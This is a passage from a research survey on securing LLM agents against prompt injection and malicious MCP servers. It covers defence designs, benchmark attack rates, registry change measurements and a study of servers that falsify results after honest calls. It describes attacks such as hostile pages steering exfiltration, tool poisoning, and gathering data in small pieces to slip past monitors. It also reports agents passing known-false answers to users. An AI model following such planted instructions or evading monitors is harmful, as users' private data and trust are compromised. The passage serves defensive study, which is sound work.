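Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, put these ideas under one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to build an agent on this principle, each of which gives up some flexibility:

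| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a hostile document wrongly classified |
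| Dual model | A model without tools reads outside text, and the planner handles only placeholders | Change the values behind the placeholders |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL, and the system runs it on the outside text | Change the text the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Influence that first query through text in the prompt |

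A fixed plan gives little protection if the planned tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only a file search and a command that moves files. A hostile file could still lead the assistant to search for sensitive documents and put them on a public network drive.

Their email assistant has a similar weakness. If the user asks it to answer a message from the attacker, sending a reply is part of the plan. Hidden instructions in the message could make the assistant search for more private information and conceal it in the reply. The user might approve this email, since it goes to the person they meant to answer.

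### Information-flow control, step by step

CaMeL applies information-flow control, a method from the 1970s that tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes several other versions for agents, including FIDES, which gives data one label for trustworthiness and another for confidentiality. A simple version has three steps:

1. Label each value when it enters the system. Its source is either trusted or untrusted, and its content is either public or private.
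2. Carry the labels through every operation. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted, and private if any of its inputs was private.
3. Check the labels before any call that sends data out. Refuse the call if the content is private and the destination is untrusted.

Let U(x) be 1 if x is untrusted and 0 otherwise, and let P(x) be 1 if x is private and 0 otherwise. For a value z made from x₁, …, xₙ, U(z) = max(U(x₁), …, U(xₙ)) and P(z) = max(P(x₁), …, P(xₙ)). The system refuses to send content c to destination d when P(c) = 1 and U(d) = 1.

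In the conference example, the labels would be:

| Value | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's address, from the user's request | Trusted | Public |
| Conference page, and the deadline on it | Untrusted | Public |
| Travel notes | Trusted | Private |
| Answer, made from the deadline and the notes | Untrusted | Private |
| Settings file | Trusted | Private |
| Attacker's address, from the conference page | Untrusted | Public |

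The email to the colleague and the attacker's email both contain private content, but the system sends only the first because the second has an untrusted destination. The system doesn't have to recognise the text on the page as an attack, which is the main advantage over a filter that looks for suspicious wording.

This works only if the system can track the two addresses separately. In an ordinary agent, one model reads the page and then writes every later call. If the second step is applied strictly, everything the model writes after reading the page is untrusted, including the colleague's address, so the system would block the email the user wanted. CaMeL avoids this by keeping each value in its own variable.

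*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks every call just before it runs, comparing the values in the call with a record of earlier values and their origins. It can detect a protected value that the model has copied or re-encoded in a common way, but not one that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

The rule about destinations also allows some leaks. The hostile page might lead an ordinary agent to add the settings file to the colleague's email. Because the destination is trusted, the rule allows the call, and the colleague receives the user's credentials. To prevent this, a policy would also have to stop untrusted text from determining which file the agent opens.

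### A legitimate task that the rule blocks

Suppose the user now asks the agent to find the organisers' address on the conference page and send them a completed registration form, which includes a passport number. The system refuses because the form is private and the address comes from an untrusted page, which is the same combination of labels as in the theft.

The refusal has some justification, because someone could have replaced the address on the page. But the address will usually be right, and the user will want the form sent. The system can ask the user to confirm the address, but then the protection depends on human attention again.

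Many ordinary tasks have this structure. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to the calendar. They consider such tasks the deepest open problem for this kind of defence, because nobody has a principled way to tell which of them an agent can do safely.

### What each defence has to know about the tools

Tool Filter, one defence that enforces least privilege, has a model choose the necessary tools at the start of each task and switches off the rest. This wouldn't stop the theft in the conference example, since the task needs all three tools. Progent also restricts the arguments passed to each tool, so it could allow email only to the colleague.

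A model writes Progent's rules from the user's request and, by default, can change them as tool results arrive. To write good rules, it needs information about what each tool and argument does, which under MCP normally comes from the server's own tool definitions. An attacker can also influence the rules through tool results, because the model uses those results when it updates the rules.

A developer who wants to separate the agents that read untrusted content from those that act has to know which tools can return text written by outsiders. A web fetcher obviously can, but it is less obvious that a calendar can too, because anyone can send an invitation. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Forgetting a label therefore removes the protection without any visible error.

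Static analysis looks for dangerous combinations of tools before the agent starts work. A host could use labels like those in MCP-SEC to warn a user whose servers together cover all three phases of a parasitic toolchain attack. Zhao and colleagues tested how well a model assigns these labels from tool definitions, measured against human judgements. The model found 98.0% of the capabilities that people had identified, and 85.5% of the labels it assigned were correct. If its misses are independent, it would recognise all three phases of a chain about 94% of the time.

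The weakness of this approach is that a useful set of office tools nearly always triggers the warning.

Li, Wang and colleagues prove a more general limit on checks made before use. They describe an email skill whose code always sends whatever text the model gives it. A harmless version includes instructions to use a fixed template, while a malicious version includes instructions to add a password. Both versions have the same code and interface, so a check that examines only those must treat them alike and can't safely exempt either from runtime checks. The proof doesn't apply to a check that can distinguish the two sets of instructions, but an attacker can try to word the malicious instructions so that the check can't.

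Zhao and colleagues recommend auditing an agent's calls for sequences in which it reads outside text, accesses private data, and then discloses that data. The legitimate task in the conference example follows the same sequence, so an auditor also needs to see each call's arguments and where they came from.

*SafeFlow* (2026) describes a system that uses tool records and messages between agents to reconstruct a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. The operator supplies fixed rules about which actions are sensitive, but a model interprets the user's intent and the agents' plans. The rules give the same decision for the same interpretation, but the interpretation can vary between runs. An audit can prevent a theft only if it finishes before the last call runs.

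### When a correct label becomes wrong

These defences all rely on someone's description of the tools, and a tool can change after it is described. Suppose a company runs a server for notes about events. Only employees can write notes, so the host labels the server's results as trusted. A month later, the operator adds public comments to the same results, but the tool definition and the label stay the same. A stranger posts a comment with an email address and instructions to send a private file there. Because the label is out of date, the system treats the address as trusted and allows the call, even though the rule is sound and nobody at the company meant any harm.

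A wrong label on a tool that receives data is just as serious. A host might label a remote time zone converter as unable to send data out, and so not check the data the agent sends it. If the operator turns hostile, it could change the tool's description to request a free-text note, and the agent could put private data in that note. The operator receives the data as soon as the agent makes the call, so it's safer to treat every call to a remote server as a disclosure to its operator, regardless of the tool's label.

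Having a model write the labels doesn't solve this if the model reads only the server's description. Guo and colleagues found that agents often give more weight to a tool's description than to what the tool does, and a labeling model could easily make the same mistake.

A host could tie each label to the pinned definition and discard the label when the definition changes. Similarly, when PACE's tool schemas, its rules about effects or the user's permissions change, PACE cancels decisions based on the old version. Neither safeguard helps if only the server's code changes. PACE's guarantees cover only the effects that a tool's schema declares, so they would not have covered the blind copies in postmark-mcp.

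### Attack success, task completion and cost in 2026

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, so it can plan nearly all of them in advance. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require a change of plan, with an average of about seven steps and 33 available tools. The tasks also include helpful third-party instructions, such as a login prompt on a checkout page, so a defence can't ignore every instruction from outside.

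Li, Wen and colleagues ran 560 attack cases against each defence. These are the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model trained to resist injection:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
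| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completes no tasks here, so its perfect security score means little. It writes its whole program before seeing any results, so it can't adapt when a page requires an extra step. Tool Filter switches off tools that the agent later needs. Progent's mistakes add up over a long task until it blocks almost every useful tool. Like CaMeL, DRIFT starts with a plan, but it uses a model to check whether departures from the plan are acceptable, which keeps the agent more useful.

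These attacks used fixed wording, so the results may overstate how safe the defences are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who revises the planted text after learning whether it worked. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo tasks, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks got through. The adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent.

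CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in these tests, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. DRIFT reduced completion by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and by about 25 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Progent and ROPE, a newer system that tracks where arguments came from, reduced it by at most seven points.

Vague requests made attacks much easier. Ma and colleagues compared requests that state the whole action with requests like "do all the tasks on my to-do list", where outside text determines what the agent does. Fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases with the vaguest requests, and in 43.3% and 63.9% with two more precise types. The defenses Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every type, partly because they often limited the agent to read-only tools when a request was vague, which also prevents it from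 completing most to-do lists.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent separately with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they ran themselves. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, and they suspect that disguising the instructions to get past Progent also made the agent less likely to follow them. With Progent, the agent completed only 27.1% of tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers tested only one adaptive design, and they work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds this kind of defence.

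PACE has the best reported results of 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues tested it on eight benchmarks with newer models. On AgentDyn with gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, it reduced the attack success rate from 19.5% to zero, while task completion fell from 74.8% to 73.6%. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool definitions, the most effective type of attack succeeded against the same model 86.9% of the time without a defence, 46.4% with Progent and 2.7% with PACE. An attacker who revised failed attacks succeeded in none of 30 cases against PACE, compared with 21 of 30 against an undefended agent. With so few cases, PACE's true failure rate could be as high as 11%.

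PACE's results warrant caution. The formal guarantees apply to a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can restore calls that one of its two checks has blocked. On a subset of AgentDyn tasks with a Qwen model, task completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. The researchers also prepared policies and tool schemas for each benchmark, which someone would have to repeat for every new MCP server. They ran the competing defences themselves, and in their AgentDojo tests the most successful type of attack beat CaMeL 28% to 36% of the time on two of three models. This is hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' finding that CaMeL was the strongest defence.

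### Training the model or restricting it from outside

The alternative to these systems is to train the model to ignore instructions in outside text. The AgentDyn results are some of the best evidence for this approach. Meta SecAlign completed about as many tasks as an undefended GPT-4o, and its attack success rate was 9.0%, compared with 37.8% for GPT-4o. Claude Fable 5's rate of 0.4% in the cross-framework tests also suggests that a model can resist most ordinary attacks without external defenses, although those tests did not separate the effect of training from other differences between models.

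Training also has the advantage that nobody has to label tools or write policies, so no label becomes wrong when a server changes. Unlike a fixed plan, a trained model can follow a helpful instruction on a checkout page and ignore a harmful one in an advert.

The strongest evidence against relying on training is how often attacks succeed when attackers keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attacks broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The attacks succeeded 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which did so well against AgentDyn's fixed wording. They also cite Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

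The 63% success rate after a hundred attempts suggests that the model resists some attacks consistently. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of the hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues therefore overstate the risk somewhat when they describe a failure rate that climbs toward certainty, but 63% is still far too high for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages.

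Enforcement outside the model can work even when the model has been fooled. Mustafa S. (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested this with two small Qwen models on 13 tasks, using a monitor that limited the agent to calls that fitted its task. The models tried to make the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attack runs, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7%.

A warning in the prompt did much less. It reduced the share of runs in which the models obeyed the attacker from 67% to 65% for the smaller model and from 86% to 55% for the larger one. Marking outside text and adding a detector lowered the share to 12% and 0%, respectively. This was better than the monitor for the larger model, but the attacks had fixed wording, and Ma and colleagues found that detectors can fail quickly once an attacker adapts.

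Outside enforcement looks more dependable when the operator knows in advance what the agent should do and who may receive its data. Its record is much weaker for open-ended work, and PACE's results need independent confirmation before they can change that. Zhao and colleagues recommend using both approaches, which makes sense because they fail in different ways. A monitor can stop the agent from sending the settings file to a stranger, but it can't detect that the conference page gave the wrong deadline. It would let the agent email that date to the colleague because every call is within the rules.

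## How often servers change, as measured in 2026

A pin or a label describes a server at one moment, so its value depends on how often servers change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often they change in the official MCP registry, a public directory where anyone can list a server. The August 2026 snapshot has 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. Only the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version could show a change.

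### Additive, breaking and silent changes

A version record can contain a short description of the server, the packages a user can install, and the web addresses of any remote versions. Kraishan compared each version with the next, which took 37,160 comparisons, and sorted the changes into three types:

- An additive change offers something new alongside the old, such as a second package.
- A breaking change withdraws a package or a remote address.
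- A silent change keeps the same identifiers but alters the description or the destination.

Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least one of these things. Silent changes affected 40.6%, additive changes 21.0% and breaking changes 15.7%, with some servers in more than one group. The most common changes were:

| Change | Servers | Share of 8,900 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Description reworded | 3,242 | 36.4% |
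| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Remote address added | 924 | 10.4% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address removed | 586 | 6.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different hostname | 370 | 4.2% |

Most of these changes are less alarming than the word "silent" suggests. Any reworded server description counts, even if the only change is a corrected typo, and about 90% of the servers with a silent change had reworded theirs. This description is a blurb of at most 100 characters for people browsing the registry, not the tool description that the model reads.

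The 40.6% may also be slightly too high. It corresponds to 3,612 servers, exactly the sum of the 3,242 reworded and the 370 moved. Unless this is a coincidence, either no server was in both groups or the total counts some servers twice.

The percentages also leave out every server with a single version. As a share of the whole registry, 21% of servers changed something.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. This median excludes servers that never changed, and the registry doesn't record installations, so Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed that day. If a developer fixes a mistake an hour after the first release, that also counts as zero days, though probably few people have installed the server by then.

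### Servers that moved to a different hostname

The 370 servers in the last row kept their registry name but changed the hostname in their remote address, which is the part that identifies the machine. Kraishan calls this the closest thing to a rug pull visible in the registry, but does not claim that any of the moves were malicious and expects that most were routine. A company moving to a new hosting provider looks the same in the data as an attacker taking over a server.

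The 4.2% figure includes servers that have no remote address to move, so the rate among servers with one must be higher. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that about 55% of the registry's servers listed a remote address on 22 August. If the same share applies to the 8,900 servers, about 7.6% of those with a remote address moved it.

Kraishan assumes that existing users follow the server to its new address, but this depends on the host. Hosts commonly keep a remote server's address in their own configuration file, as *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes. Such a host would keep using the old address until someone updated the file, so the move would mainly affect new users and any client that looks the server up again.

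A takeover can also happen without any change in a directory. In mid-2025, Li and Gao found 304 cases in which a directory linked to a GitHub account that its owner had since renamed. GitHub forwards visitors to the new account, but anyone can register the old name and put their own code there. The forwarding then stops, and the directory's link leads to the attacker's code.

### The registry does not record tool definitions

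None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry has no field for one. The operator of an email server could rewrite its tool's description to steer the model without changing the registry entry. An operator can also reword a server's registry description without changing its tools. The registry therefore can't show changes to tool definitions, which matter most for tool poisoning, and Kraishan's rates can't be used to estimate how often those changes happen.

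For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers from npm. Between each server's first version and its latest, 32.5% of the original tools changed and another 22.1% disappeared. The most common changes were reworded tool descriptions and new tools. The sample leaves out servers that the researchers couldn't get running, so it probably favours well-maintained ones.

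The text that steers the model therefore changes often in ordinary maintenance, and even changes made in good faith can cause failures. Liu and colleagues had a model write realistic updates to working servers, then tested agents on the updated versions. One update added optional minimum and maximum prices to a train ticket search. GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains.

*ProbeID* (2026) found seven tools whose results drifted while their pinned versions stayed the same, so a registry that recorded every definition would still miss some changes.

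### Silent changes and security weaknesses

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for eight kinds of security problem. Among the 6,699 that had several versions, servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). The odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without. For example, if 7% of the other servers had a finding, about 18% of the servers with a silent change would have one.

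The findings come from matching text patterns in code, and many are false alarms. Kraishan checked 294 by hand and judged 56% of them real. The most common serious finding was that a server accepts connections without proper access control, and 71% of these findings were real. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan estimates that 7.6% of the scanned servers have a high-severity problem, compared with 11.1% before correction.

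The odds ratio also doesn't account for other differences between the two groups. Servers that were older or had more code tended to have more findings, and an older server's description has had more time to change. Kraishan suggests that silent changes and weak security both reflect an immature development process, which seems plausible. A silent change may therefore be an easy way to spot careless engineering, but it is not evidence that an operator will turn hostile.

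### No overt tool poisoning in 14,353 servers

The scan found no tool poisoning among 14,353 servers. For zero cases among n servers, the method Kraishan uses puts the upper end of the 95% interval at z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. Here that is 0.027%, or about one server in 3,700.

That bound is too low, because the scanner searches tool definitions but recovered them from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. The others were effectively untested for tool poisoning. With n = 4,238, the upper bound rises to 0.09%, or about one repository in 1,100.

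Even this bound covers only overt poisoning of the kind the scanner's four patterns describe, such as telling the model to ignore earlier instructions or hide something from the user. An attacker could escape all four by disguising the text or phrasing it as ordinary policy. Kraishan also couldn't measure how much poisoning the patterns catch, because there were no positive cases.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) built 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve types of attack, and tested scanners on them. MCP-Scan detected only four, all with poisoned tool descriptions.

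A remote server also doesn't always run its published code, and its operator may send a hostile definition only briefly. A server like postmark-mcp, whose tool definition was harmless, would pass too.

Other studies report anything from almost none to over 11%, largely because they count different things:

- Li and Gao found 14 malicious descriptions among 44,499 tools, or 0.03%, and most looked like demonstrations. They also found two demonstrations of shadowing. Their search covered only Python servers and only descriptions with a particular attention-grabbing tag.
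- The often-quoted rate of 5.5% comes from *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (2025). The researchers ran MCP-Scan on a random sample of 83 repositories, so the figure rests on four or five cases.
- VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) reports that a model flagged 1,408 repositories, or 7.9%, as probably malicious by design. When the author checked some by hand, they included security demonstrations and careless beginners' code.
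- *Exposed by Design* reports problems under the heading of tool poisoning on 47 of 414 live servers, or 11.4%. This category also includes other checks, and nobody has measured how many of its alarms are false.

One check in *Exposed by Design* tests for rug pulls. It requests a server's tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or with one tool call in between, and compares the tools' names and schemas. It would miss a change to the description alone, as well as the productivity-suite server, which adds hostile text only after three calls. The study doesn't give a separate count for this check, so it provides no rug-pull rate to compare with Kraishan's zero.

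Overt poisoning like that in published demonstrations therefore appears to be rare in registry code, probably affecting fewer than one server in a thousand. No comparable estimate exists for disguised or temporary poisoning.

### Following the registry for 89 days

Kraishan worked backwards from one snapshot, while Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, used 120 copies of the same registry saved between 30 April and 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time. Bharti hashed each server's whole record and, separately, its description, and counted a change whenever a hash differed from the one in the previous copy.

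On a typical day, 1.47% of records changed. If a different set of servers changed each day, about 36% would have changed after 30 days:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

The measured figure was only 11.9% because the same servers kept changing. Among servers with enough observations, 75.2% never changed, while the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes. Descriptions changed more slowly, on 3.3% of servers within 30 days and 6.9% within 89 days. The 89-day figure is less certain because it covers only servers that were in the registry early on.

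Bharti's results are more consistent with Kraishan's than the headline figures make them look. About 25% of the servers in Bharti's study changed in 89 days, compared with 21% of the whole registry in Kraishan's over a longer period. But Bharti counted a change to any field in the record, while Kraishan looked at fewer fields.

New servers changed most often. Bharti followed one group of servers from their first week to their tenth, and their rate of change fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 servers per day. A user who waits a few weeks before installing a new server would avoid some of the early changes, although an attacker can also delay a malicious change.

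### Why checking the busiest servers misses most changes

An auditor who can't recheck every server might start with those that have changed most in the past. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by their changes during the first 44 or 60 days, then counting how many later changes an auditor would have caught by rechecking only the top 5%.

The top 5% of the ranking included 26% to 29% of the known servers that later changed any part of their record, but only about 20% of those that changed their descriptions. The auditor would have caught roughly one in ten of all the servers that changed their descriptions, counting those that joined the registry after the ranking.

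Past changes do help predict later ones. In a separate comparison, 13.8% of servers that had reworded their description did so again in the second half of the study, compared with 2.8% of the others. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever reworded their description. A 5% audit budget covers 609 servers, enough to check nearly all of the 613, and most of the later changes come from servers with a clean record or no record at all.

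Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and also sweeping the whole registry at regular intervals. Based on the July data, about 39 descriptions change a day. A weekly sweep would add about 2,700 checks a day, and a monthly one about 630.

Bharti runs a commercial scanner that does this kind of checking, so he has a financial interest in the recommendation. But the data behind the ranking test are public, so others can repeat it. Of his own scanner's 18,543 verdicts, 747 (4.0%) were out of date, as they applied to descriptions that were no longer published. About half of these were out of date from the start because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

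These measurements cover only the registry's description of each server, so a server whose tools became malicious while its entry stayed the same would count among the stable 75%.

### What asking about every change would cost

Suppose a user has ten servers that change at the registry's average rates. The chance that at least one record changes within 30 days is 1 − 0.881¹⁰, or about 72%. The chance that at least one description changes is about 29%. If the host prompted the user about every new record, the user would see four or five prompts a month, mostly about the same one or two servers. Few of them would give the user any information about the tools.

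Asking about changes to tool definitions would be more useful, but the number of prompts is harder to estimate. The servers Liu and colleagues studied averaged 18 versions each, so ten of them would have had about 170 updates. MCP was twenty months old when the study appeared, so the ten servers would have had at least eight or nine updates a month. Many updates don't change the definitions, so there would be fewer prompts than updates.

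The share of tools that changed gives a minimum number of prompts. Afsar found a median of eight tools per server, so ten typical servers have about 80. If 32.5% of those change, the user has to reapprove 26 tools over the same period, or slightly more than one a month. New tools and repeated changes would add to this. A reasonable guess is therefore one to nine prompts a month, though actively developed servers could cause more.

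Few of these prompts would show an attack, even though five a month isn't many compared with a prompt before every call. Suppose that 0.09% of servers turned hostile in a year, which treats the upper bound for overt poisoning as a yearly rate. About one user in 110 would then have a hostile server. At five prompts a month each, 110 users would answer about 6,600 prompts a year, and perhaps one would show an attack. People who have approved every previous change are unlikely to read that one closely.

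A change of hostname is a better reason to interrupt someone. Bharti's copies of the registry cover an average of 12,400 servers over 89 days, or about 3,000 server-years. Kraishan counted 441 moves over a longer period, so the rate is below 0.15 moves per server per year. Kraishan recommends that a move require new consent, which at this rate would mean fewer than two prompts a year for a user with ten average servers.

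The central review of tool definitions that Trail of Bits advises would spare users most of these prompts, but the reviewer would first have to obtain the definitions, which often means running the server. Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen npm servers from the registry, without repairing any or supplying credentials. Of these, 48.8% started and completed the opening exchange, 13.3% needed credentials, and nearly all the rest failed to start properly. New servers would add to the reviewer's work. The registry gained about 195 a day between mid-July and late August, five times the number of descriptions that changed.

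Kraishan proposes that the registry store the tool definitions for each version and publish the differences, so that a host could show the user which sentence had changed. This would make updates from honest publishers much easier to review. But a hostile publisher could submit harmless definitions to the registry and serve different ones, so the host would still need to compare the registry's copy with what the server sends.

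## Servers that keep their definitions and change their results

A host could compare every tool definition with the approved copy and still miss a server that changes only its results. Suppose a user approves a tool that looks up share prices. A year later, the server starts returning prices that are 8% too high, and the model bases its advice on them. The tool's name, description, schema and version number are unchanged, so a check against the pinned definition finds no difference.

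Attacks on definitions and attacks on results need different defences. A definition reaches the model before it chooses a tool, so the host can hold back a new version until someone has read it. Results arrive only after the call, and most tools are useful because their results vary, so the host can't approve them in advance. Checks on the agent's requests, such as those in ToolContractGate, don't stop attacks on results either, because the request is what the user wanted.

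A malicious server can put instructions to the model in its results. According to *ChainWatch*, the security company CyberArk extended tool poisoning to error messages and other output in this way. The server can also return false data. A wrong share price, for example, contains no instructions, so a model that has learned to ignore injected instructions may still rely on it.

### A server that lies from call N

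Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (August 2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, describe a server that answers honestly at first and alters its answers from a certain call onwards. Let rₜ be the true result of call t, and let A be the attacker's alteration. The server returns:

- rₜ if t < N
- A(rₜ) if t ≥ N

With N = 6, the server returns five true answers and alters every later one. When the changes begin depends only on the number of calls, not on what the agent asks. With N = 0, the server alters every answer from the start.

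The productivity-suite server used a similar count to switch its definitions, but in this attack the definitions and permissions never change. The attacker controls one server and cannot alter the user's request, read the model's private reasoning or interfere with other servers. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite postmark-mcp and MCPoison as real precedents, but neither attack worked by giving the model false answers.

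### Nine ways to alter an answer

The nine variants fall into three families. In a structural violation, the reply has a valid format but lacks something the agent needs. For example, a customer record might normally come with a note that the phone number is private. If the server drops the note, the agent has no reason to hide the number. The variants are:

- **Service denial:** the server returns an empty list or lets the call time out.
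- **Dependency hijack:** the attacker compromises a component or outside service that the server relies on, which cuts the reply short.
- **Verification metadata omission:** the server removes privacy notes or redaction instructions, as in the example.
- **Partial authorisation failure:** the server reports success but leaves out restrictions that a fully authorised reply would have included.

In semantic corruption, the reply is complete but wrong. A shop's server might report that an item is out of stock when it is in stock. The variants are:

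- **Semantic reversal:** the server flips a value like this one, or reverses a list so that the wrong entry comes first.
- **Entity spoofing:** the server returns real data about a different company, place or repository.
- **Continuous feature drift:** the server moves its answers a little further from the truth with each call.

Scope expansion uses the reply to draw the agent into something outside the tool's job. A map server might return a route together with a request for the user's login key. The variants are:

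- **Tool scope escalation:** the server tries to get the secret in one step.
- **Cross-tool lateral movement:** the server gathers small pieces of data over many calls, to avoid monitors that look for large transfers.

### How often agents accepted the altered answers

Rostamzadeh and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten tasks for each of the nine variants in each of four domains: financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. Each of the 360 tasks needs several tool calls, because an agent that finishes before call N never encounters the attack. N varied between tasks. Six models attempted the tasks, with a limit of 15 calls per session.

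GPT-4o also recorded the true and altered values for each task, so a program could score the final answers by matching. An attack succeeded if the agent used the altered value, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation. Only sessions in which the agent received an altered result counted. This is a sensible way to measure how models respond, but it doesn't estimate how often users would encounter a server that alters its results.

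The attacks succeeded in 69.5% of these sessions on average, from 60.2% with GPT-5 to 74.1% with GPT-4.1. The variants differed much more than the models did. The ranges below run from the most to the least resistant model, first without a defence and then with SHIELD, a monitor by the same researchers:

| Variant | Success without a defence | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Service denial | 94.3–100.0% | 94.3–100.0% |
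| Dependency hijack | 27.5–90.0% | 22.5–58.3% |
| Verification metadata omission | 75.0–100.0% | 25.0–52.5% |
| Partial authorisation failure | 70.0–100.0% | 0.0–75.0% |
| Semantic reversal | 67.5–100.0% | 22.5–50.0% |
| Entity spoofing | 79.5–94.6% | 69.7–81.3% |
| Continuous feature drift | 68.6–85.7% | 37.1–42.9% |
| Tool scope escalation | 5.3–11.4% | 3.2–11.4% |
| Cross-tool lateral movement | 0.0–54.8% | 0.0–39.3% |

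Claude Opus 4.8 resisted hostile instructions much better than false data. In Shaikh and Montaruli's cross-framework tests, where the attacker mostly used poisoned definitions, it failed in only 1.5% of runs. Here it accepted 80% to 100% of the answers in the three semantic corruption variants.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training that teaches models to resist injected commands but leaves them treating a tool's data as true. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their scope expansion attacks may instead have been less convincing. Opus 4.8 was also the model most vulnerable to cross-tool lateral movement, at 54.8%, so its resistance to instructions is incomplete. Each of these figures comes from at most 40 sessions.

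Studies of accidental faults also find that agents overlook false data. In 1,920 trials, *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents noticed faults that produced an error but tended to miss wrong values in a normal-looking reply. Reasoning versions of the models noticed less than the ordinary versions. *AgentCheck* (2026) asked five agents for India's current population and supplied a 2011 census figure in a reply that included the year. Three agents gave the figure as current.

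### Whether the honest period causes the success

Rostamzadeh and colleagues claim that the honest period leads the agent to accept the altered answer. They argue that a model would find the same manipulation far easier to refuse on the first call. Their formula covers that case, N = 0, but they report no results for it. They also don't break the results down by N, which they name as a natural next experiment. Their tests show that agents accept altered answers after an honest period, but don't establish that the honest period is the cause.

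The missing control would run the same tasks with the same alterations present from the first call. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar control in a different setting, where it compares each model with a version that has no memory of earlier rounds.

A tool can fool agents without first returning correct results. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models corrupted search results from the start. When the false answer was plausible, the models adopted it 68.0% of the time on average, and 56.4% of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching. Some agents questioned the result in their reasoning, and even stated the right answer there, but still gave the user the false one.

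In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the first suitable result in data analysis tasks, again with no honest phase. The share of tasks that GPT-based agents completed correctly fell by 26 to 39 percentage points.

These rates don't show how much the honest period adds. In a smaller test by Yang and colleagues, Opus 4.8 and three other recent models adopted plausible false search results about half the time, well below Opus 4.8's 80% to 100% after an honest period. Trust could explain some of the gap, but so could the questions. A model may already know who leads a country, but it can't know today's share price, so it has less reason to doubt a false one.

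Some evidence suggests that a partner's track record affects how much models rely on it. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models pairs of histories about an imperfect partner. In all 36 pairs, several models changed their reliance on the partner when the evidence called for it and kept it steady when it didn't. But those models saw whether the partner had succeeded. An agent that receives five honest share prices usually gets no confirmation that they were right, so it has learned little about the server's honesty.

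### When the server withholds the data

Service denial succeeded in almost every session, but this is weak evidence about the models because the agent had only one server to ask, and that server returned nothing useful. The attacker's stated goal includes making an answer unavailable, so the attack seems to count as successful even if the agent tells the user that the data is missing. The results with SHIELD fit this reading, since the recorded success rate hardly changes even though SHIELD detects the empty reply and stops the task.

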